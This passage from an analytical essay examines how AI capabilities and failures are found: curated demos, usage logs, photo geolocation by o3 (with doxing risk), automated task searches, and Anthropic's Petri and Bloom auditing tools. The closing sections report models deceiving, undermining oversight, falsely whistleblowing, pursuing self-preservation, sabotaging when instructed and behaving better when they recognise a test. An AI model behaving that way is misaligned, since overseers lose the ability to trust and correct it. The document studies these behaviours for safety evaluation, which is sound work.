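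The DeepMind group has also become slightly more cautious. It originally wrote in the abstract of *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* that Veo 3's abilities indicate that video models "are on a path" to becoming general-purpose vision models, but the abstract listed by the machine-learning conference ICML for 2026 has "may be on a path".

### What selected examples prove

How much a single success proves depends mainly on how easily it could have happened by luck. GPT-4V's answer of 8.94 for the triangle would be hard to guess, because there are hundreds of possible answers. Its total of 11 apples is weaker evidence, since anyone who glances at the photograph might guess a number between 10 and 15. The correct count for each row is better evidence than the total, because someone guessing a number from three to six for each of the three rows would have only a 1 in 64 chance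 of getting them all right.

Readers also need to know how many attempts the researchers made. Suppose a model has no real skill at any of 300 tasks but has a 1% chance of giving an acceptable answer to each by luck. Researchers who try every task once will get about three successes, and if they report only those, the model will seem to have three new abilities. A team that spends weeks with a new model can easily try several hundred tasks, so it needs to repeat any surprising success on fresh material.

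Selected examples, however many, cannot show how often a model fails. The 124 figures in *The Dawn of LMMs* give a good idea of the range of GPT-4V's abilities but almost no idea of its average performance. The way researchers present their work can also make a model look more successful. The project page for Google DeepMind's *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* displays the demonstrated tasks but puts the failures in a section that visitors must click to open.

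Examples of failure can be selected in the same way, because a critic can always find a picture that a model gets wrong. Failures are most informative when they form a pattern that persists across different wording and material. Veo 3's tendency to reflect objects along the wrong axis comes closer to this than any single failed video, because it appeared across a test set and did not improve with more attempts.

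Exploring by hand is still a reasonable way to search. A fixed test would not have led the Microsoft researchers to draw arrows on photographs, an idea that others were then able to test properly. Adding the missing counts also takes little extra work. The 12 attempts at each of the 62 exploratory tasks came to 744 videos, about 4% of all those the DeepMind group made.

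## What users do with images and what they discovered after release

A research team can try a few hundred tasks on a new model, while millions of users try far more, mostly to get something done. Their conversations show what people ask of a model, and users occasionally publicise an ability that surprises them.

Ye, Counts and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, analysed 42,617 conversations in which people had uploaded an image to Microsoft's assistant Copilot. They repeated much of the analysis on 23,413 ChatGPT conversations that contained an image. Their study, *From Images to Tasks*, came out in October 2026, but the Copilot conversations date from August and September 2024, and the ChatGPT conversations from November 2024 and January 2025. The study records what people asked for, not whether the model succeeded.

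### Labelling conversations without seeing the images

To protect users' privacy, the researchers never looked at the images. Software removed names, contact details and other personal information from each transcript. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then wrote two summaries of at most 50 words each. One described what the user wanted, and the other described the image and the task the assistant had to perform on it. Every later step used only these summaries.

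The same model drew up the list of capabilities. It started with categories from earlier benchmarks, read 10,000 conversations in batches of 200, and revised the names and descriptions after each batch. The final list had ten capabilities: recognising things, applying knowledge, reading text in images, writing, reasoning, analysing data, coding, processing documents, editing or generating images, and judging positions and layouts. Ten was the maximum the researchers had set, but the model still produced only eight to ten categories when they raised it to 20, so the limit probably made little difference. GPT-4o mini then gave each conversation a main label and, where appropriate, a second one.

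Two people checked the model's labels by labelling 200 conversations from the summaries. The researchers measured agreement with the F1 score, which is 1 when two sets of labels match exactly and 0 when they have nothing in common. The two people scored 0.78 against each other, and the model scored 0.76 and 0.77 against them, so it agreed with each person about as much as they agreed with each other.

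A second check tested whether the summaries had lost anything important. People labelled another sample of 200 conversations, once from the transcript and once from the summaries. The two sets of labels had an F1 score of 0.73 and shared at least one label for 91% of conversations. Nobody saw the images in this check either, so if a user uploaded a photograph and typed only "help", the assistant's reply was the only evidence of what the photograph showed.

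### What people asked for

About 74% of the Copilot conversations required more than one capability. The most common pair was knowledge and writing, in 3,563 conversations (8.4%). One user wanted exam questions for a software engineering course, and another wanted help completing a mental health case worksheet. Recognition and reasoning came next at 8.1%, often for homework such as calculating the impedance of a circuit from a diagram. Other people wanted a disability claim drafted from screenshots of messages, or a fantasy cricket game programmed from sketches of its screens.

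Each conversation could have at most two labels, so the study can't show how many tasks needed more than two capabilities, as the cricket game surely did.

The counts for single capabilities are less dependable. The study's main table lists 7,136 conversations that involved reading text in images and 2,653 that involved reasoning. A table in its appendix gives 3,804 and 8,676, although both tables are supposed to count main and second labels together. If 74% of 42,617 conversations had two labels, there should be about 74,000 labels, but the main table adds up to about 37,000 and the appendix table to about 59,000. Recognition comes first and knowledge second in both tables, so those two rankings seem reliable.

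Editing and generating images was the most common main capability in the ChatGPT data, partly because the data don't distinguish images users uploaded from images ChatGPT made. The conversations came from only 7,676 people, all using desktop computers in the United States.

Sorting conversations into ten broad categories is a poor way to find an unknown capability, because a new use will usually fit one of them. A request to work out where a photograph was taken could count as recognition plus knowledge, along with 3,330 conversations about logos, lecture slides and other subjects. Only 62 of the ChatGPT conversations fitted none of the ten categories. That is a good result for a classification scheme, but it gives little indication of how many of the other 23,351 contained something nobody had seen before.

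### How image tasks differ from text-only tasks

Ye and colleagues also compared the image conversations with an equal number of text-only ones. Software turned each summary of a user's aim into a long list of numbers, giving similar lists to summaries with similar meanings. If the lists are treated as points in space, the distance between two points roughly measures how different the two tasks are.

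The researchers used two methods to decide whether an image task fell outside the range of the text-only tasks, and vice versa. One of them, the nearest-neighbour method, measures how far a task is from the closest tasks in the other group and counts it as outside if the distance is too large. By this method, 76% of image tasks fell outside the text-only range, and 43% of text-only tasks fell outside the image range.

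The second method, an isolation forest, repeatedly cuts the space at random and counts how many cuts it takes to separate a point from the rest. Unusual points need fewer cuts. The researchers choose in advance what share of the original group should count as unusual, and this choice strongly affects the results:

| Share of the original group counted as unusual | Image tasks outside the text-only range | Text-only tasks outside the image range |
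|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.6% | 0.02% |
| 0.5% | 19.9% | 0.18% |
| 1% | 29.6% | 0.37% |

So the share of image tasks that lie outside the text-only range could be 8% or 76%, depending on the method. The direction of the difference is much more certain. It stayed the same when the researchers removed words such as "image" and "chart" from the summaries. It also appeared in the ChatGPT data, though there the isolation forest put at most 9% of image tasks outside the text-only range. In a third comparison, the researchers trained one copy of a language model on each group's summaries and measured how well it predicted the other group's. The copy trained on image tasks predicted text-only tasks better (a perplexity of 66) than the copy trained on text-only tasks predicted image tasks (77).

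A task can differ from the usual text-only tasks without needing an image. Two people read 200 of the image conversations and judged that, on average, only 30% of the tasks would have been impractical with text alone. In many of the others, people probably sent a screenshot of code or a spreadsheet to avoid retyping it. Testers could therefore try most of these tasks with typed prompts, but they would first have to think of them.

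### What benchmarks test instead

Benchmark designers also have trouble thinking of tasks. Ye and colleagues collected 253 papers on multimodal benchmarks from a catalogue last updated in May 2026, and had language models extract the tasks and label them with the same ten capabilities. After they removed tasks without still images and some very broad ones, 866 remained. For each pair of capabilities, they divided the pair's share of the benchmark tasks by its share of the Copilot conversations. A ratio below 1 means that benchmarks underrepresent the pair.

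| Capabilities combined | Share of Copilot conversations | Benchmark tasks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition and reasoning | 8.1% | 218 | 3.12 |
| Reading text and recognition | 2.3% | 40 | 2.00 |
| Knowledge and recognition | 7.8% | 85 | 1.26 |
| Data analysis and recognition | 2.7% | 9 | 0.39 |
| Knowledge and writing | 8.4% | 16 | 0.22 |
| Coding and reasoning | 2.0% | 2 | 0.11 |
| Coding and recognition | 3.9% | 3 | 0.09 |

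Benchmark tasks mostly require something easy to mark, such as a label, a number or a short explanation, while users often want a finished product. A benchmark might test whether a model can say what a chart shows, but a user wants to know how to act on it. The few coding tasks in the benchmarks include redrawing a plot or adjusting the style of a web page to match a screenshot, whereas Copilot users wanted whole programs.

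The exact ratios are uncertain because two language models disagreed about the labels of 500 benchmark tasks, more than half of the total. A third model decided those labels, and a person checked only 71 of its decisions. But even if the models had missed three tasks that combined coding and recognition, the ratio for that pair would rise only from 0.09 to 0.18, so the shortage is real on this measure.

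The measure counts kinds of task but ignores the size and quality of each benchmark, so an excellent one with thousands of programming problems would count no more than a poor one with 20. The comparison also matches conversations from 2024 with benchmarks published as late as 2026, when people may have been asking for quite different things. It still helps developers decide what to test next, because it identifies common requests that few benchmarks cover.

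### Locating photographs with o3

OpenAI released its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025. Within a week, The Statesman reported on people using ChatGPT to find out where photographs had been taken. The models could crop and enlarge parts of an image and search the web while working on an answer, and users could watch them do it.

The programmer Willison (2025), in *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, recommended taking a photo without obvious landmarks and typing "Guess where this photo was taken". He first had to switch off ChatGPT's memory, because the model was using information from his earlier conversations. With memory on, users could mistake the use of such information for an ability to work out the location from the photo.

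A second post, Willison's *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* (2025), describes a more careful trial by Sam Patterson. In the online game GeoGuessr, players see a place at street level and mark on a map where they think it is. Patterson, who ranked just below the game's top division, played five rounds against o3 and narrowly lost on points, although his guess was closer in three of them. Five rounds are far too few to show who is better, but they are good evidence that o3 can play the game.

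Patterson also tested whether o3 was reading the GPS coordinates that phones store with a photograph. He gave it pictures with false coordinates and reminded it to check the coordinates. In one case they pointed to Bangkok, and o3 replied that this was nowhere near the Andean coffee-growing region in the picture.

TechRadar's *You can't hide from ChatGPT* describes less successful attempts. In one, o3 considered a London bookshop, rejected it because the roof didn't match, searched for several minutes and stopped without an answer. In another, it placed a selfie with a blurred background in midtown Manhattan, with low stated confidence, and was mostly right. It did better with a screen grab of the same scene without the blur.

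### What OpenAI already knew

OpenAI had tested this ability a year and a half earlier. According to its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the company used public photo datasets to measure how well GPT-4V could identify places, and recognised that the skill could expose people who didn't want to be found. OpenAI found that in most cases the model could identify a place no more precisely than its city, and concluded that this made it less likely that someone could find a person with the model alone.

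OpenAI also sampled prompts from the more than a thousand people who tried GPT-4V before its general release. About a fifth of the sampled prompts were general questions about an image, such as what, where or who it showed. In July 2024, *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models* reported that current models were already "very capable image geolocators". The researchers found this somewhat surprising and called the privacy risk immediate.

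So photo location was already a known capability when users made it famous in 2025, though it is less clear whether OpenAI knew how precise it had become. OpenAI (2025) reported in the system card for o3 and o4-mini whether the models refused to identify people in photographs, but gave no results for locating places. It may have run such a test without publishing it, or relied on the old finding. OpenAI does warn in the card that tests of dangerous abilities give only a lower bound, and that "novel interactions" could bring out more.

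By 20 May, OpenAI was advertising the skill. Its national security lead, Katrina Mulligan, demonstrated o3 at a conference on geospatial intelligence, the analysis of images and maps for security purposes. According to Via Satellite's *OpenAI Demos Geospatial Capabilities of New Reasoning Models* (2025), the model identified an Australian desert from an overhead image and a district in Bulgaria from a street-level one. It also used the kind of rabbit and the grass in a NASA photograph to work out that it was taken at Cape Canaveral. The NASA photograph is the weakest of the three examples because the model may have seen it with its caption during training.

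Mulligan said that OpenAI had not explicitly trained the models for this work and called the improvement over o1, an earlier reasoning model, a "major capability jump". She added that the company was in the "very, very early stages of figuring out what these models can do". Like Altman when he spoke about GPT-6 Astra, she was promoting a product, but her account fits the rest of the record. OpenAI knew of the skill, did not train for it directly, and published no new measurement of it when it released the model.

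In a second case, users asked for an ability that OpenAI was withholding. From March 2023, blind and partially sighted people tested GPT-4V in Be My AI, an app that describes images from a phone's camera. The number of testers grew from nearly 200 to 16,000 by September, when they were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. They repeatedly asked the app to describe people's faces, including their own. OpenAI had already tested whether the model could identify people and had trained it to refuse for privacy reasons. The testers showed OpenAI how much the restriction disadvantaged them, but they did not reveal a new capability.

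Claims that users discovered a capability in an image generator also need checking against what the developer has published. OpenAI's launch examples for GPT-4o already included invented fonts, so a user who later posted one as a discovery would have been repeating them. After Veo 3's release, the developer's own researchers published a long list of unplanned uses.

### How well models locate photographs

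To measure properly how well models locate photographs, researchers need new photographs whose locations they know and a count of the failures. For *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 photographs in California with iPhones, many of them staged to look like selfies and other pictures that people post online. They asked 13 models for the address of each photograph and compared the answers with those of 268 crowd workers, who could search the internet but had little experience of locating photographs. California's privacy law treats a location as precise if it is accurate to within 1,850 feet (564 metres), so the researchers also counted how often each model came that close.

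| | Photographs answered | Median error on those answered | Within 564 m, out of all photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 99% | 37.2 km | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 6.1 km | 13.8% |
| o3 | 81% | 5.5 km | 14.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 4.6 km | 19.7% |

GPT-4o's error looks by far the smallest only because it answered so few questions, probably the easiest ones. The last column allows a fairer comparison. There, o3 located only about 15% of the photographs precisely, though that was more than twice the crowd workers' rate. A circle with a radius of 564 metres covers one square kilometre, so even a precise answer may not identify the right house.

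The models were less accurate with photographs taken at or near homes, where privacy mattered most, than with pictures of people in public places. They were slightly less accurate still when a home photograph also showed a recognisable person. All 500 photographs come from California, a heavily photographed state. The researchers also collected 50 Google Street View images from various American states, but models may still do worse in countries with fewer pictures online.

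Luo and colleagues' results also suggest that the ability existed before the trend. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, did almost as well as o3. GPT-4o had given no usable answer for some photographs, but when the researchers told it to reason about the visual clues first, it answered 74% of them and placed 11.6% within 564 metres. Its typical error was 15.5 kilometres, considerably worse than o3's, but its rate of precise answers was not far behind. This version of GPT-4o dates from November 2024, five months before the trend. Someone who had asked it only "Where is it?" would have concluded that it could rarely locate a photograph, though the main problem was the prompt.

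The models used many kinds of clue in the photographs, including building styles, plants, light, licence plates, street signs and rubbish bins. *Not Where You Think* (2026) later tested models on 525 ordinary photographs from around the world, with the stored location data and obvious identifiers removed. General features of a scene mostly helped models find the broad area, while precise answers depended more on small, distinctive local details. The paper uses this finding in a defence that changes a few of those details so that the picture seems to come from somewhere else. The defence made several models much worse at locating pictures precisely.

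### Why the successes spread

People are more likely to share successes than failures. Suppose 100,000 people each try one photograph and the model locates 15% of the photographs precisely, about o3's rate in California. That gives 15,000 successes and 85,000 failures. If people post 10% of the successes but only 1% of the failures, readers will see 1,500 successes and 850 failures, and the model will seem to succeed 64% of the time. Other people will then pass on the most striking posts, which makes the impression even more misleading.

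This bias matters little when the question is only whether a capability exists. A few successes can be good evidence that it does if users have ruled out memory, stored coordinates and pictures the model may have seen in training. Viral posts are also an easy source of ideas for testers. But they can't establish how often the model succeeds or when it first could. Showing that the developer was unaware of the capability requires searching the developer's earlier documents.

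Some discoveries probably never spread. A model working out where someone is standing makes a good video, and anyone can try it, but an unexpected ability to check customs forms might remain known only to a few importers. People with a criminal use for an ability also have a reason to keep quiet about it.

Usage records are better for finding these quieter cases, because they include conversations that nobody would post. A developer with access to full transcripts can look for a particular kind of request and notice when it suddenly becomes more common. But users ask mainly for things they believe a model can do, so an ability that nobody suspects will leave few traces. The records also rarely show whether the model was right. A developer can count how many people ask where a photograph was taken, but most of them won't tell the model the correct location.

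## Automated searches for capabilities and failures

A program can look for abilities that users would never think to test. It can invent thousands of tasks, run them on the model and score the answers, with no person involved until the end. Automated Capability Discovery, which Lu and colleagues published in 2025, works this way. One model, called the scientist, invents tasks for another, called the subject. The same model can play both parts, as GPT-4o did in the main experiment.

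### How the search works

The program keeps an archive of tasks and starts it off with a few trivial ones, such as repeating "Hello, world!" exactly. It then goes through these steps again and again:

1. The scientist receives one earlier task in full and summaries of several others. Its instructions are to propose something different that might reveal a surprising ability or failure.
2. It writes a "task family" as a short Python program, which contains two versions of the task, the instructions for the subject and a scoring rule. If there is one right answer, the program can check it directly. Otherwise it can call an automated judge, which is GPT-4o again.
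3. The program runs a trial and shows the scientist the result. The scientist can then correct its code or change the difficulty, up to five times.
4. Software finds the five most similar tasks in the archive, and GPT-4o decides whether the new one is "interestingly new" compared with them. If not, the program throws it away.
5. The subject tries the task five times, writing out its reasoning before each answer. It passes if at least 60% of the attempts succeed, which means three out of five.
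6. The program stores the task and its result, and later rounds build on them.

These settings limit what the search can find. The subject gets one text reply of at most 1,000 tokens, with no tools or pictures, so a skill that needs a long program or an internet connection will not show up. The search also tends to miss abilities that work only occasionally, because the subject must succeed three times in five to pass. Google DeepMind researchers studying Veo 3 counted one success in 12 as a sign of an ability, but an ability that works that often has only about a 0.5% chance of passing here.

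### What 5,000 rounds produced

The main experiment ran for 5,000 rounds and cost $450, or about ten cents a round. The novelty filter let through 1,330 tasks, so each new task really cost about 34 cents. Software sorted them into 25 groups by similarity, and GPT-4o gave the groups names. By the automated scoring, GPT-4o solved about 89% of all the tasks, but the groups differed a good deal:

| Group | Tasks | Solved, by automated scoring |
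|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and emotional intelligence | 61 | 100% |
| Legal texts and contracts | 41 | 100% |
| Recipes | 32 | 100% |
| Scientific reasoning and experiment design | 69 | 98.6% |
| Moving and rotating things in space | 51 | 74.5% |
| Puzzles in logic, language and geometry | 104 | 70.2% |
| Advanced mathematics | 31 | 54.8% |

GPT-4o scored best on tasks that usually have no single right answer, such as interpreting laws and drafting contracts, and worst on tasks that usually have one, such as mathematics. Its perfect record on the 41 legal tasks fits lenient grading better than flawless work, although those tasks may also have been easier than the mathematical ones.

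The search was still finding new tasks when it stopped. About 20% of proposals passed the filter at the end, compared with an average of 27% over the whole run. Lu and colleagues conclude, surely correctly, that they had not fully uncovered what GPT-4o can do. But this rate can't be used to estimate how many tasks remained, because the Good–Turing estimate doesn't apply directly to a search that deliberately seeks novelty. GPT-4o also judged which tasks were new, and if it was too lenient, the rate would stay high however long the search ran.

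Three shorter runs of 500 rounds, each from a different random start, covered much the same range of tasks. Lu and colleagues call this a stable "capability signature" of the subject model. The overlap could just as well come from the scientist model, which may propose the same topics each time.

### What a different scientist found

Lu and colleagues tested this by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet invent the tasks while GPT-4o remained the subject. This time 2,873 tasks passed the filter, or 57% of the proposals, and they fell into 46 groups. GPT-4o still did the novelty checks, so the increase came from the proposals. Claude's tasks were more abstract and mixed more fields. They included music theory, languages for imaginary species, and biology inspired by quantum physics.

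Both runs tested the same subject model, yet the second credited it with far more abilities. The number of tasks therefore depends as much on the scientist as on the subject, so it isn't a valid way to compare how capable two models are. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientist models together, which makes sense because Claude's tasks covered most of the areas that GPT-4o's did and many others.

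But many of the extra tasks are hard to score. One asks the model to invent a language, with a tense system based on quantum superposition, for a species that navigates a dark sea by echolocation. GPT-4o can write a page that sounds suitable, and no fact could show it to be wrong. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks are extremely difficult to score definitively.

Results were more informative when GPT-4o wrote tasks for a different model, Llama 3 8B, which is small and open. The search found 1,395 new tasks in 27 groups. Llama passed only 28% of the puzzles, and on one of them it repeated the same two deductions about a Norwegian and a Swede until it ran out of tokens. People who used small models already knew about such loops, but GPT-4o could not have learned of the failures of this version of Llama from its training data, which ended before that version came out.

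### Checking the showcase

Lu and colleagues picked out some results by hand as especially surprising. In one, GPT-4o succeeded at a spatial reasoning task that asked it to describe a solid from three views. From the front, the solid is a square 4 units high with a triangle 3 units high on top, for a total height of 7. From the side, it is only 5 units high, including the triangle. The correct answer was that the views contradict each other, because a solid can't have two different heights.

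GPT-4o described a square pyramid that was 3 units high from base to apex but had a total height of 5. From the front, a pyramid would look like a triangle with no square under it. The puzzle could work if the reader ignored the word "square" and imagined a pyramid 3 units high on top of a block 2 units high, but the answer doesn't mention a block. GPT-4o wrote the puzzle, answered it and marked its own answer correct. Three researchers who were looking for impressive examples then missed the mistake.

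They also report that GPT-4o solved a new variant of Einstein's riddle, a logic puzzle about the residents of five houses, with 17 clues. They had searched for this variant online and not found it. However, the version in their appendix has 15 clues, which match the well-known text that *Life International* printed in 1962, including the cigarette brands. GPT-4o may have worked out the answer, but it could also have remembered it. It could also have remembered the solution to the three-by-three magic square, another listed success, which has been known for centuries.

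In two of the successes from the Claude run, the answer doesn't match the instructions printed above it. One set of instructions asks for a sentence in the invented language Lojban, but the answer explains a sentence in Ithkuil. The other describes an echolocating species called the Resonants, but the answer is about the Chromavores, who live on a gas planet. Each task family has two versions, so the paper most likely prints the instructions for one version above the answer to the other.

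The same mix-up may explain one of the showcased failures. The instructions call for a cipher built from ten colour words, but GPT-4o used ten animals. Lu and colleagues present this as a failure to follow instructions. However, the animal cipher encodes all 16 letters of "THE QUICK BROWN FOX" correctly, so the answer was right if the other version of the task called for animals.

Some of the failures are real. When asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, GPT-4o answered 10 instead of 12. Anyone can verify that this answer is wrong, and a program can repeat the check thousands of times.

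### What an automated judge misses

The pyramid shows why it is risky for one model to write, answer and mark a question. Somebody else trying to solve an impossible puzzle would probably notice the contradiction, but a model that missed it when writing the question is likely to miss it again when answering and marking. Lu and colleagues asked people to check the results, and they judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They had up to two minutes per task, which is enough to see that the instructions make sense but hardly enough to add up the heights in three drawings. Even if all their judgments were correct, about 100 of the 1,330 tasks would be faulty.

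The same people judged whether GPT-4o's answers were correct. Their verdicts agreed with the automated ones with an F1 score of 0.86, on the scale where 1 is perfect agreement. That is less impressive if most answers were good. Suppose people accepted 80% of them. A judge that approved everything would then have an ordinary F1 score of

2 × 0.8 / (1 + 0.8) = 0.89.

Lu and colleagues describe some of their F1 scores as class-balanced, which would correct for this, so the objection may not apply to the score of 0.86.

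More worryingly, people judged that GPT-4o succeeded much less often as tasks got harder, while the automated success rate hardly changed. Agreement was lowest on the very difficult tasks. The people may have been too strict with answers they could not follow in two minutes, but the automated judge may also have accepted any answer that sounded expert. Neither verdict is dependable on the hardest tasks, where an unknown capability would matter most.

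The judge also failed some correct answers. It rejected GPT-4o's answer of 490π/3 for the volume of a truncated cone, and it rejected 1 and −2.5 as the solutions to 2x² + 3x − 5 = 0. Lu and colleagues blame the way the program extracted the answers. Overall, the judge passed bad answers slightly more often than it failed good ones.

Even a careful judge cannot check the results of some tasks. At the end of a run, the system writes a report on the subject's abilities. The report on GPT-4o cites its success with origami instructions as evidence of strong spatial reasoning, but nobody had tested the instructions by folding paper, and such instructions can be wrong even when they are clear and well ordered.

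The search also needs some way to recognise a discovery. Lu and colleagues first asked people which results surprised them, but people marked about 37% of the tasks, far too many to be useful. They then asked the model to predict what people would find surprising, but it flagged trivial successes and missed failures that the researchers thought remarkable. In the end, the researchers chose the examples themselves. The search can produce candidates with very little effort, but a person still has to identify which ones matter and check that they are true.

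### Searches that use images

Lu and colleagues left images to future work, and nobody seems to have published a version of the whole loop with images. An image task needs a picture whose contents the scorer knows, in addition to the words and scoring rule that a text task needs.

The nearest counterparts solve this problem for abilities that people have named beforehand. In *Large Language Models as Automated Aligners for benchmarking Vision-Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 wrote questions from written descriptions of the pictures rather than the pictures themselves. The descriptions covered the objects, how they related to one another, and the text on any signs or labels. The researchers randomly sampled 50 questions for each of 16 skills, 800 in all. *AutoBench-V* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used image generators to make the pictures as well. A user states which ability to test, and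 the program produces suitable pictures and questions. The researchers tried it with five abilities on nine models. Because the pictures are new, no model can have seen them in training, but the generator may not have drawn exactly what the program asked for.

*Uncovering Intrinsic Capabilities* (2025) looks for capabilities in how a model learns instead of in new tasks. The designers of one image benchmark had sorted its 162 kinds of question into 32 groups, but when the researchers sorted them by the model's learning behaviour, they got only three. This suggests that categories that seem natural to people can be a poor guide to a model's skills. But the method rearranges existing questions, so it can't find a task that the benchmark lacks.

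### Training a model to ask harder questions

A search can also improve as it runs. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write questions that another gets wrong. They used reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program rewards some outputs and changes the model's weights to make similar ones more likely.

Their system has three parts. The questioner sees a photograph and writes two questions about it. The answerer, which is the model under test, replies. A third model, the verifier, checks the questions and the answers. A valid question must be grammatical, must stand on its own, must need the picture and must have one clear answer. If it is valid and the answerer gets it wrong, the questioner earns

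reward = scale × [(1 − s) + 1/(1 + c)],

where s is the similarity to the most similar question that the answerer has already got wrong on the same photograph, and c is the number of recorded questions from all photographs that begin with the same two words. A valid question that the answerer gets right earns nothing, and an invalid one costs a penalty.

The part in brackets keeps the questions varied. A question on a new subject (s = 0.1) with a new opening (c = 0) scores 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 times the scale. A question much like an earlier one (s = 0.8) that begins with "How many" for the hundredth time scores only 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.21 times the scale.

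Jain and colleagues used 1,000 photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. In the main comparison, both the questioner and the answerer were Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model with 3 billion weights. The fourth column below combines the second and third.

| Questioner | Valid questions | Valid questions answered wrongly | Valid failures per 100 questions asked | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
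| Untrained | 83.7% | 32.2% | 27 | 109 |
| Fine-tuned on existing tests of weaknesses | 83.9% | 37.0% | 31 | 99 |
| Fine-tuned repeatedly on its own successes | 88.4% | 38.4% | 34 | 103 |
| Prompted to follow up on earlier answers (ConMe) | 76.6% | 39.9% | 31 | 107 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.4% | 47.6% | 40 | 126 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 86.7% | 50.7% | 44 | 109 |

Reinforcement learning clearly found more failures. It also covered the most skills, but only without the earlier fine-tuning. A language model sorted the questions into skills and left out any skill with 20 or fewer questions. The two versions with reinforcement learning covered 11 skills that no other method did, including detecting damage and following a path, but missed six that the simpler methods covered, such as recognising clouds.

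When Jain and colleagues removed both rewards for variety, the failure rate rose to 66.7%, the highest in that experiment, because the questioner had settled on a few templates such as "How many…". Choosing a version by failure rate alone would therefore have meant choosing the one that discovered the least.

Early in training, the questions were short and named an object directly. Later ones described the object by its details, in one case as a surface sprinkled with grains, so the answerer first had to work out which object the question meant. One asked the answerer to pick out a traffic light just left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. A model might fail this question because it can't combine positions in a picture, or because a photograph has no compass directions, which would make many people hesitate too.

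### How far to trust the failure rates

The training rewards the questioner for exploiting such doubtful cases. The questioner earns the same reward whether the answerer makes a mistake or the verifier wrongly marks a correct answer as one. If confusing questions often misled the verifier, the questioner would learn to write them.

Jain and colleagues guarded against this by having a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, produce the final scores. They then compared Gemini's judgements with those of five people per example. Gemini and the people agreed on 80% of 2,000 judgements about whether a question was valid, and on 75% of 1,200 about whether the answerer had failed. Jain and colleagues describe this as strong agreement and say the human study confirmed the advantage of reinforcement learning.

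The first figure is weak when one allows for chance. Gemini accepted about 83% of the questions. If people accepted the same share but chose at random, the two would agree on

0.83² + 0.17² ≈ 72%

of them, so 80% is only a little better. The second figure is more reassuring. About half the answers were failures, so chance agreement would be close to 50%, and 75% is halfway from there to perfect. Still, people and Gemini disagreed about one verdict in four, so the failure rates in the table are rough. The ranking of the methods is safer, as long as Gemini's errors are about equally common for each of them.

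The answerers were small open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. A frontier model would presumably fail far fewer of these questions, but the results suggest that a better questioner would partly make up for this. An 8-billion-weight answerer got 29.4% of valid questions wrong when the questioner had 3 billion weights, and 39.0% when it had 7 billion. On questions about recognising the parts of a computer screen, its failure rate rose from 23.5% with the smaller questioner to 50.0% with the larger one. Someone who had used only the smaller questioner would have thought that the stronger answerer had mostly overcome this weakness.

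The method needs only the answerer's replies, so outsiders could in principle use it on a model whose weights are secret. To search for capabilities instead of failures, the program would have to reward unexpected successes, such as right answers to questions that every earlier model gets wrong. If it rewarded every right answer, the questioner would learn to ask easy questions, such as what colour the sky is. The search would still depend on a verifier that knows the right answers.

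### Agents that audit other models

Some developers use automated searches to look for bad behaviour rather than lack of skill. Anthropic's *Petri* (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions, 2025) is one tool for this. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as the model working for a company and coming across signs of fraud. An auditor model then acts out the situation with the model under test. According to Anthropic, the auditor can send messages, invent tools and the results of using them, and roll the conversation back to try another approach. Petri then analyses the transcripts and picks out the most interesting ones.

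Anthropic tried Petri on 14 frontier models with 111 such descriptions. It elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight, whistleblowing and cooperation with people who wanted to do harm. *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source AI safety audit tool* (Holguin, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 behaved badly least often, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 were more deceptive. Anthropic called the results preliminary. It also makes Claude, so an independent ranking would carry more weight. Anyone can attempt one because the tool is public.

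Some models reported wrongdoing when nothing wrong was happening, apparently because the story sounded like one about wrongdoing. This failure was visible because the tests also included harmless scenarios. If every scenario had contained a real crime, the reports would have looked like good judgement.

A behaviour that turns up in many audits may be very rare in ordinary use, because the auditor steers the model towards bad behaviour and can go back and try again. Petri is also less open-ended than the search by Lu and colleagues, because people write the starting situations and the surprises come from what the model does within them.

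Another weakness is that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added measures to make the conversations more realistic, as well as 70 new scenarios and results for newer models. By then other groups had adopted the tool, including the British government's AI Security Institute. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that Anthropic had used it on Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in a joint project with OpenAI.

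Bloom, a narrower tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, tests for one behaviour that a researcher names. It writes many scenarios and measures how often the behaviour occurs and how severe it is. Anthropic says it generates tests this way because fixed tests can end up in the training data of later models, and because models can improve so much that an old test no longer measures anything useful.

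The launch results cover four behaviours on 16 models. Storyboard18's *Anthropic launches Bloom to study real-world AI behaviour* lists them as encouraging a user's delusions, carrying out long-running sabotage when instructed, self-preservation and favouring oneself when judging. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) report in *Bloom* that the tool's verdicts correlated strongly with their own labels. Bloom also reliably distinguished ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately made misbehave. This second test is better than anything in the search by Lu and colleagues, because the researchers knew the right answer beforehand. Someone could test a capability search similarly by training an unusual skill into a model and counting how often the search finds it. But Bloom needs somebody to name a behaviour first, so it can only measure behaviours that people already suspect.

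### Whether models explore openly

Automated Capability Discovery depends on a model that keeps producing new ideas. An experiment with pictures gives some reason to doubt that current models do this well without a given goal.

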